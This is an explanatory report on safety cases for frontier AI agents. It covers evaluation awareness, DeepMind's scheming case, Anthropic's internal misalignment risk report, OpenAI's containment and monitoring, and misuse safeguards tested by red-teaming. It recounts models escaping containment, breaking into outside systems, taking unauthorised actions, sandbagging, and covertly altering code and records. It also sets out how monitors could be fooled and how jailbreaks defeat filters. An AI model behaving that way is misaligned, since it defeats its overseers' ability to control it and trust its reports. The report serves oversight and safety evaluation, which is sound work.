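Li and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They gave models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use, wording the question in 20 ways. On two sets of test tasks, GPT-5.4 identified at most 5% of the records as tests with one wording and more than 89% of the same records with another. A tester who had tried only the first wording would have concluded that the model could not recognise those tests.

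Earlier researchers chose five questions that worked well on one model and used them on all the others. When Li and colleagues picked the best questions for each model separately, measured ability rose by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is more than half the gap between the weakest and strongest of the 12 models they later compared. A safety case that relies on low scores should therefore list what the testers tried, show that the last few improvements made little difference, and leave a margin for what the testers didn't think of.

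### Models that recognise tests

All 12 models that Li and colleagues studied could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. The researchers used 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. Developers have since released newer models, so the trend matters more than the exact figures.

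These scores measure what models can recognise when somebody asks. During a task, a model may never consider the question, or may consider it and behave no differently. The scores could also be too low, because a model might hide what it knows. Neither Li and colleagues nor earlier researchers have tested whether models answer honestly. The records of real use came from public sources, which may not resemble any one developer's traffic.

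Testers sometimes read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, looking for signs that it has recognised the test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so these counts give only a minimum for how often this happens. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

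Evaluation awareness weakens behavioural tests most. Suppose the unsafe model in the reviewer's example recognises the test often enough to pass it 90% of the time instead of 50%. A pass then raises confidence that the model is safe from 90% to only 90.5%, so the test is hardly worth running. Evaluation awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is, because a model that thinks nothing real is at stake may do things it would not do in real use. Passes on capability tests are less affected because the model still has to do the task, although some models have cheated by using their knowledge that they were being tested.

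Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish how recognisable each test is alongside its results. This would take little effort and let reviewers give less weight to the least realistic tests, but it would not make those tests more realistic. If a model recognises most tests, its safety case needs support that doesn't depend on the model behaving in tests as it would in real use, such as permissions that the agent cannot change or safeguards tested on the assumption that it is trying to cause harm.

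### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case on scheming shows how these problems combine. The company argued in two steps that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used internally, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs two abilities. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled people, so that it can get past oversight. The other is basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows enough about its own circumstances to act on them.
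2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. Since step 1 requires the two together, lacking either would be enough.

The evidence for the second step was a set of tests. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, records no successes in 50 trials on 8 of the 11 tests of situational awareness. On the other three, the highest success rate was 42%. The model also did poorly on three of the five tests of stealth, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold.

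A model that fails all 50 trials could still have a success rate of up to about 6%, according to the rule of three. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts is unreliable but has the ability, and an agent in daily use may get far more than 20 attempts.

The outside reviewers went further in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* by comparing how well the evidence fitted each claim and its opposite. They gave their ratings in words because they considered the probabilities too subjective.

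| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the company's tests | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situational awareness that the tests looked for | Moderate |
| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

Support fell from moderate to weak because the poor results had other possible explanations. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked for essentially the same behaviour, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave them much evidence about stealth, and a model could fail some of the others because it planned badly. Most tests examined the model alone in a single session, whereas an agent may have tools and a memory that lasts between sessions. The tests also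 recorded only what the model did, so they could not distinguish a model that was unaware of its situation from one that was aware but did not act on it. The company listed sandbagging as a possible flaw but took no measures against it.

The comparison with people was weaker still. A developer can't claim that a model falls short of top human-level stealth without knowing how well people do on the same tests. Google DeepMind had results from very few people, and warned readers to take them "with a pinch of salt". Barrett and colleagues add that on two of the five stealth tests, the comparison went against the company's argument.

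Small samples make comparisons between models and people almost meaningless. If three people out of five succeed at a task, the 95% confidence interval for the human success rate runs from about 15% to 95%, and nearly any score a model gets will fall inside it. *Physical AI* notes that even with 20 trials on each side, the difference between 60% and 70% may be due to chance. A claim about the most skilled people also requires testing some of them, or showing how much less skilled the participants are.

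The first step of the argument had little evidence behind it. The company cited expert consensus that situational awareness is necessary, but the reviewers found that its sources supported only a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. One of the two main sources also discusses ways AI can go wrong without situational awareness. The company argued that stealth is necessary because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm. The reviewers called this an intuitive analogy and cited the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike accidents in response. Google DeepMind's own tests also supported the reviewers' objection, since models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

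Barrett and colleagues also conclude that if the model is safe only because overseers would catch anything short of expert stealth, the company has really made a control argument. It then needs evidence about the overseers, such as how much work they review and how often they catch planted faults, and the published case has none. The claim also wouldn't carry over to a customer with different oversight.

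The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one or had meant it as research. It succeeded as research because the company published its tests and listed many of the flaws itself, which allowed outsiders to find the rest.

One of the reviewers' objections would apply to any safety case built this way. They argue that engineers typically want failure rates of around one in a billion for a system able to cause severe harm, and that testing a system from the outside cannot show this. The rule of three supports them, since showing such a rate would take three billion independent runs without a failure. But the objection is weaker against a more modest claim. Google DeepMind could have specified which teams used the model and what permissions it had, tested the whole agent with its tools and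 memory, and claimed only a failure rate that its tests could support.

Such a claim would still not hold for long. The company expected its case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. Developers work hard to improve planning and awareness of context because these make agents more useful, but the same improvements undermine an argument that an agent is unable to scheme.

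## Agents used inside an AI company

AI companies never release some of the models they use internally. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed one called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its top model at the time. Staff "heavily used" Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The company did not plan to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

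### Why a case for public release is not enough

A safety case for a public product does not cover agents used inside the company. The internal model is newer, so the company has less experience with it. Staff also give it permissions that no customer's agent would have, including access to the code and data behind the next model. A faulty agent at a bank harms the bank and its customers, but a faulty agent that writes training data could pass its fault on to later models. The company also has to rely on its own staff and monitors to notice misbehavior, because an internal model lacks the many public users who might report it.

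In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A rule requiring a safety case only before release would not have applied to it.

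The documents that companies write to comply with the law contain little about internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and EU law, covers internally used models only "in some cases". The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

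### How Anthropic's argument fits together

The fullest published argument about internal use is the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic considers the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The section excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. The argument covers Mythos 5 and Model 2 as of 15 July, a month before publication, so staff were already using Model 2 when outsiders first saw the safety argument.

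Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model could put too little effort into safety research in general, or undermine particular safety projects. It could plant flaws in code or in training data to help later models. It could copy itself outside the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

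The argument then divides misalignment into three kinds. Anthropic has reason to believe that known misalignment exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, meaning that it affects the model's behaviour across a broad range of situations and so ought to show up in training or tests, or it can be context-dependent, meaning that it appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, Anthropic breaks the risk into

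chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated low together with the harm (Claim 4) | Rated low together with the chance (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

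Claim 1 supports most of these ratings. Claims 7 and 8 deal with risks outside the table.

### The eight claims

Claim 1 is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to assess and control them. The evidence is that the models did badly on tests of hiding their reasoning and disguising their actions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise the tests. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its training had exposed the models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. This pressure could teach a model to leave out thoughts that graders dislike, making its written reasoning weaker evidence for Claim 1.

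Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but it judges that they were trying to do the task well and were not pursuing a larger aim. When it made that judgement, it had not yet examined the records of an incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by AISI. Two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed this incident and three earlier ones partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model with these tendencies may do little damage when drafting a report, but it is much more dangerous when a security control is in the way of a training run it has to finish.

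Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it in four ways, each with its own rating.

| Support for Claim 3 | Rating it gives to such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic did not find it in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways | Unlikely |
| Researchers who trained models to be misaligned had to do so deliberately, and the results were not subtle | Somewhat unlikely |
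| The training of these particular models probably did not produce it | Somewhat unlikely |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment would probably have found signs of it | Unlikely |

These reasons are not independent, because the record of earlier models and the alignment assessment both depend on the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment. If models hid their misalignment well enough, neither reason would hold. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

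Claim 4 is that the expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low, though Anthropic is less confident in this than in Claim 3. It gives weaker versions of the same four reasons and adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, which it thinks current models cannot do. Mowshowitz found little in this argument beyond an appeal to experience. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is less dangerous, because it could be triggered when the model is confident that nobody is testing it.

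Claim 5 is that safeguards are "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from the known and context-dependent kinds. The safeguards include automated scans of agents' records after the event, reviews of code changes, contained environments and filters that block some actions. For harm that Anthropic could reverse, the argument is that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors. The monitors would probably catch at least one, and staff would then respond.

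The chance of catching an agent depends heavily on how many bad actions it attempts. Suppose monitors cover 80% of an agent's work and catch 30% of the bad actions they cover, so each attempt has a 24% chance of detection. The chance of catching at least one attempt is 99.6% over 20 independent attempts, but only 42% over two. This argument therefore doesn't cover a model that waits for one good opportunity or acts only where monitoring is weak. Scans after the event also do little against irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself out of the company. Anthropic argues separately that it would catch this and limit the damage. Mowshowitz was unconvinced and saw no reason to expect the damage to be limited if Model 2 did escape.

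Anthropic's record on detection is mixed. After learning of OpenAI's trouble, it searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth case from January, which the company identified in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, which covered roughly 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, and the search found nothing else as serious. The cases show that serious misbehaviour can go unnoticed in records for months. They are not direct evidence about the monitoring of staff use, because all four happened in test environments built by an outside partner, where the models had been told they were in a simulation. Mowshowitz also points to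 an instance in the risk report of agents running without monitoring or restrictions and with access to sensitive resources.

Claim 6 is that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz rejects even this, arguing that misalignment that is still unknown must already have escaped detection. Anthropic relies mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely to exist.

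Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger. A payroll team that argues from a list of hazards needs the same side-claim. The main support for Claim 7 is that Anthropic thought carefully about its list. Mowshowitz objects that a company's success against the dangers it prepared for is poor evidence about the ones it did not foresee. He considers most of the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident incidental to what the models were trying to do, and a list of deliberate acts of sabotage covers that kind of damage poorly.

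In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low because it thinks that corrupting a model without being detected would be difficult and that few people would have a motive to do it.

### An overall rating of "low"

Taken at face value, the claims imply that the risk from the eight pathways is very low. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low" instead, one step worse than in February, because recent incidents had made it less certain. It also lists four ways in which the argument could be wrong:

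- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Models may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The first and third of these would undermine several claims at once, so Anthropic was right to lower its confidence in the whole argument, not just one branch.

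The verbal ratings make the result hard to use. If "very unlikely" in Claim 3 means 2%, and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated in Claim 6 means 60%, the chance of severe, pervasive misalignment that safeguards fail to contain is 0.8% (2% × 40%). If "very unlikely" means 10%, the chance is 4%. Not every such case would end in catastrophe, but Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% as an example of a tolerable chance of catastrophe, and readers can't tell from the word "low" whether Anthropic's estimate is above or below that. The evidence doesn't support precise figures, but a range would let a decision-maker see which claim contributes most to the risk and compare the total with a limit.

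### METR's October review

METR reviewed this part of the risk report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some details but none of its conclusions.

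According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned the methodology. It had responded similarly to the February report's section on automated research. A board should not treat this kind of agreement as approval of the safety case. If reviewers believe the conclusion for reasons the company did not give, the written argument has not justified it, and that argument may fail for the next model even if the conclusion is right for this one.

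Reviewers who see only a report can check whether its conclusions follow from its premises, but not whether the premises are true. Claim 5, for example, depends on how much of the agents' work the monitors cover and how often they catch planted misbehaviour, and someone has to inspect the system to find that out. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher did this by spending weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could also have seen the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models, whose reasoning Anthropic can read, would find it very hard to do the same.

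That result supports Anthropic's claims but also shows how much they depend on Claim 1. The monitors were not strong enough by themselves. They work because a model has to write out its plans where people can see them, so a newer model that plans without writing anything down could weaken the whole argument even if the monitors stay the same.

Outside evaluators are gaining better access to AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Jurkovic and colleagues also expect different terms for their future work with Anthropic.

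### OpenAI's requirements before staff can use a model

OpenAI separates research on a new model from its use by staff, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before staff can use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes what the company relies on at each stage.

| | Research | Staff use |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can reach | A contained environment without internet access | The internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure |
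| Main protection | Containment and monitoring | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Main evidence | Continual tests in which OpenAI's strongest models try to get out | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor |

During research, OpenAI assumes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone. The model may not have finished its safety training, it may take a vast number of actions that no person checks, and researchers may run it on a far larger scale than customers would. 日本時事新聞 gives the example of the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

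Letting staff use a model removes much of its containment, so the safety case needs different evidence. Some of OpenAI's tests look for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of past work by Codex, its coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave. Because replays resemble real work, models are less likely to recognise them as tests. OpenAI also monitors all use and installs the same filters that the public version will have, which are meant to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

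OpenAI has published measurements of how quickly its safeguards worked. On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot over the internet. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff did not stop the job for 2.5 hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and detecting internet access triggers an automatic stop. The automatic stop probably matters more than the 35-second stop, because most of the delay in September came after a person had started checking.

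These requirements are not yet a safety case. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company still thought developers should already have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published half of what a reviewer needs. Anthropic's risk report explains why the company thinks the risk is low, while OpenAI's account is clearer about what a model must pass before it gets more access. A good safety case for internal use would connect the two by giving each claim a test and specifying which permission the model loses if it fails.

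### Capabilities research as a separate purpose

An agent used for capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful, needs a separate safety case even if it has the same permissions as an agent that writes ordinary code. Even an obedient agent could speed up research so much that the company has too little time to understand each model before building the next. The top-level claim therefore has to cover the pace of research, which is also the basis of Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

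Agents already do much of this work. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Calvin criticized Anthropic partly because Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei called both this and the company's heavy spending on faster research ordinary business.

In November, however, Amodei announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This gives the company time to find problems before the model can influence its successors, but how much it learns depends on what it does in those two weeks. If staff gave the model 1,000 monitored jobs a day, none of them capabilities research, and saw no serious misbehaviour, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 4,700 jobs. That evidence would be useful,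 but it would cover only misbehaviour that the monitors can recognise, in jobs that resemble the later research. Problems can also take far longer than 14 days to come to light, as the incident from January 2026 did.

Anthropic will also need a strict definition of capabilities research. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in the training software may think of it as coding help, even though the fix could speed up development of the next model. Blocking the new model's access to the training systems for 14 days would be easier to verify than asking staff to judge the purpose of each request. A reviewer should also ask what finding would extend the wait, because a fixed delay would end on schedule even if the evidence of safety were weak.

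### Long-running agents and whole sequences of actions

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model that could work alone for very long periods disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. It also misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes this partly to the model's persistence. When it met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way round it, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

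In one case, staff told the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only to an internal channel. The public benchmark's instructions asked participants to publish their entries. The model followed those instructions instead, and spent an hour finding a way out of its contained environment to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but six later record-setting entries cited it. No harm resulted, but if the model had published confidential code, closing the entry would not have undone the leak.

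In another case, the model took a series of steps to obtain solutions it was not supposed to see. A safeguard that checked actions one at a time did not recognise their combined effect. OpenAI concluded that a monitor must consider the outcome a whole sequence of actions is leading towards, as well as whether each action is allowed.

Problems that are rare in short tests can also be common in long jobs. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying something forbidden at each step. It would do so in about one in 200 tests of 50 steps each, so a small set of tests could easily miss the problem. In jobs of 5,000 steps, it would do so about 39% of the time. These figures assume that the chance stays the same throughout a job, but OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long jobs.

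OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to keep following instructions over long jobs, and gave users a better view of what the agent was doing. A new monitor follows the agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a person has looked at it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and staff judged all the missed cases to be of low severity.

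The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but replays are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the model may not misbehave again in a replay, partly by chance and partly because the recreated environment is imperfect. Tests built from old failures also cannot show that the next model will fail in the same ways. The Hugging Face incident happened in the same month as OpenAI's report, during a security test rather than ordinary staff use, so success in one internal setting did not carry over to another.

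### What a reviewer should demand for three internal uses

A company should make separate safety cases for the different ways its staff use agents, because coding help, unattended research and safety work differ in who sees the results, how soon they see them, and whether anyone can tell good work from bad.

| Use | Evidence to demand | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Coding help | Proof that agents cannot install unreviewed changes, and trials in which reviewers face planted faults at their normal workload | Reviewers approve changes faster than they could read them |
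| Unattended research | Tests as long as the real jobs, recent attempts to break containment, and measured times to detect and stop a bad run | Containment has been tested only against weaker models |
| Safety work | Tasks with known answers hidden among real ones, and repetition of important results by people or unrelated models | The only check on the agent comes from a copy of itself |

For coding help, the most important evidence is often about how well people review the agents' changes. If agents submit 400 changes a day and 20 engineers each have two hours to review them, each change gets six minutes. A trial in which engineers catch 95% of planted faults when given half an hour per change doesn't show how many they would catch in six minutes. If they miss too many faults in six minutes, the company can hire reviewers, submit fewer changes, or keep the agents away from the most sensitive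 code. Engineers should spend the most time on changes to the training software and to the monitors themselves, because a fault there can conceal other faults.

Nobody checks each step of unattended research, so containment has to work until somebody intervenes. If the company detects a problem after 15 minutes and stops the agents 35 seconds later, 10,000 agents that each act once every ten seconds would take about 935,000 actions before the stop. The reviewer should ask what the worst of those actions could be, given the agents' permissions. Monitoring is enough if every action the agents could take is reversible. If an action could release a model or reach an outside system, the company needs a barrier that works even when nobody has noticed the problem, and evidence that models at least as capable as the agent have tried and failed to get through it.

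Safety work is the hardest of the three to support, since the agent may be helping to produce the evidence for its own safety case. In simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that frontier models covertly changed code and mislabelled records to influence later events. An agent that labels test transcripts could similarly make a dangerous successor look safe. If it mislabels 1% of transcripts at random, a person who checks 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But if it mislabels only the few that would change the decision, a random check will probably miss them, so people should check every transcript that could affect the decision.

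Poor effort is harder to detect than a wrong label. Anthropic argues that it would probably catch a model that deliberately held back on safety research. Mowshowitz agrees, at least over time, if the model underperforms consciously, but not if it simply lacks motivation, which he thinks already happens to some extent. Comparing the agent's work on safety problems with its work on equally difficult capabilities problems could reveal a gap. The company would first have to show that the problems are equally difficult, which is hard in a field where many answers are unknown.

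Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment argument and published the result in the risk report. One of Claude's objections was that training might have fitted the models to the alignment assessment. Including such a review is sensible as long as the company gives almost no weight to approval from the model under assessment. Its objections can still be useful, since people can investigate them independently.

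## Agents released to the public

A company that releases an agent to the public no longer chooses who uses it or what for. If ten million people use the agent and one in 100,000 wants to commit a serious crime with it, that is 100 would-be criminals. Honest users will give the agent tasks that nobody tested, and passwords and permissions that the developer never sees.

The safety case for a publicly released agent has to cover misuse as well as the agent's own mistakes and misalignment. Developers of the most capable agents can no longer argue that their agents are incapable of causing harm, at least through cyberattacks, so they need what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls a control safety case.

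### Making misuse take too long

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant. Its top-level claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The safeguards can be breakable, as long as getting past them takes so long that most attackers give up first.

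The developer estimates the yearly harm in three situations: without the assistant, with an unprotected version, and with the protected version. In each case the expected harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and the integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. The harm the assistant adds is R with the protected assistant minus R without it.

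Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Suppose an attacker needs answers to r requests and can make use of Q answers a day. With the unprotected assistant, this takes r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

s(r/Q + E(r)) = g(r/Q)

where g is the chance of success with the unprotected assistant and s is the chance with the protected one. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later.

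The following numbers are invented. Suppose the 100 would-be criminals each attempt a cyberattack that would do $100 million of damage. Ninety give up after three months, and ten keep going for a year. Tests show that the safeguards triple the time an attacker needs, so attackers make as much progress in a year with the protected assistant as they would in four months with the unprotected one, and as much in three months as they would in one.

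| | Chance of success after 3 months | Chance after a year | Expected successes a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19 | $19 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 10% | 2.8 | $280 million |
| Protected assistant | 0.2% | 3% | 0.48 | $48 million |

The unprotected assistant would add $261 million of expected harm a year and the protected one $29 million. If the limit is $50 million, the developer can release the protected version.

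Most of the inputs to the calculation are guesses. Safeguard tests measure only the extra time attackers need. Tests of the model's abilities help estimate attackers' chances of success with an unprotected assistant, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chances without AI. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

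The guess about patience matters greatly, because the ten persistent attackers account for $20 million of the added $29 million. If 20 of the 100 attackers were persistent, the added harm would be $48 million. The calculation also assumes that the assistant doesn't change the number of attempts. If its release attracted another 100 similar attackers, the added harm would be $77 million, well over the limit. This is a particular problem for agents, because one person can run many of them at once. A decision-maker should check whether plausible changes to the guesses would change the conclusion, as they do in this example.

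The 2025 argument also covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It is based on the assumption that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping these people along one route to harm. An agent that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems could also help experts. Experts would probably be better at getting past the safeguards and might be more patient, so the developer needs a separate estimate for them.

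### Red-teaming the safeguards

To measure the extra time, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps of a real attempt, and a red team tries to get useful answers from the protected assistant. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected assistant would give). The developer then plots how many requests each tester got answered against the hours spent. Because banning testers would interrupt the main test, the developer tests account bans separately and adds the delay they would have caused.

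These hours are weak evidence unless the testers are at least as capable as the attackers and try as hard. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with a record of getting past safeguards, giving them everything an attacker could obtain, and paying them for success. The testers should not own shares in the developer, because they would gain from a release. They may also attempt the requests in any order, which makes their task easier than a real attack and the estimate more cautious.

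Anthropic once opened a test of this kind to the public. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. Another used a nearly universal technique, and the other two needed several techniques.

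A universal jailbreak weakens the safety case far more than a narrow one. The worked example assumed that every request takes the attacker extra time. If an attacker spends a month finding a technique that works on everything, later requests take almost no extra time, and the attacker has 11 months of nearly unrestricted help.

AISI counts more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming against Anthropic's filters, with one fully successful attack. That is impressive, but one success is too few to estimate how long a successful attack usually takes. If successes come at random and at a steady rate, the result is compatible with an average of anywhere from about 660 to 146,000 hours per success. After a release, a million users who each spent an hour attacking the filters would put in about 270 times as many hours as the testers did, and any of them could publish what they found.

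AISI has since defeated the same filters with an automated attack, which also worked against a filter that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Developers can therefore no longer measure the effort misuse takes by human hours alone, and must also find out what an automated attack would cost. AISI's result also suggests that safeguards should look for patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone.

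### Responding when the estimate rises

Because people keep finding new techniques, the developer must keep testing after release. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a forecast that harm will exceed the limit. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, but they checked whether it was short enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. In their example, harm took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed time to finish their work.

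Suppose instead that harm in the worked example above rises immediately to the unprotected level. One month without working safeguards would bring the year's added harm to about $48 million, just under the limit, while two months would bring it to about $68 million. The safety case would then depend on the developer being able to act within a month, and the developer should practise doing so before release. For attacks that take only days, even a month is too long. Clymer and colleagues do not solve that problem.

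### Different access for different users

A developer can offer the same model to different groups with different safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. These organisations used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

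On 9 June Anthropic released two products that are built on the same newer model but need different safety evidence. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, went on general sale (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

| | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A few trusted partners | The public |
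| Main protection | Choice of partners | Filters, training to refuse, and later searches for misuse |
| What the safety case has to show | Partners use the model only for defence and protect their accounts | Determined attackers cannot get its most dangerous abilities |
| What would defeat it | A thief takes over a partner's account | Somebody finds a universal jailbreak |

Fable 5's filters sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. Anthropic intends to block requests that mainly help attackers, such as writing malicious software, and high-risk work that professionals do legitimately. It allows much low-risk work and intends to allow plainly harmless jobs such as debugging. As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

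Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

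Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that made the model unusually dangerous. If so, the bypass worked but barely changed the expected harm. The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to tell such a bypass from a serious one, so a safety case should list in advance the findings that would lead to a suspension.

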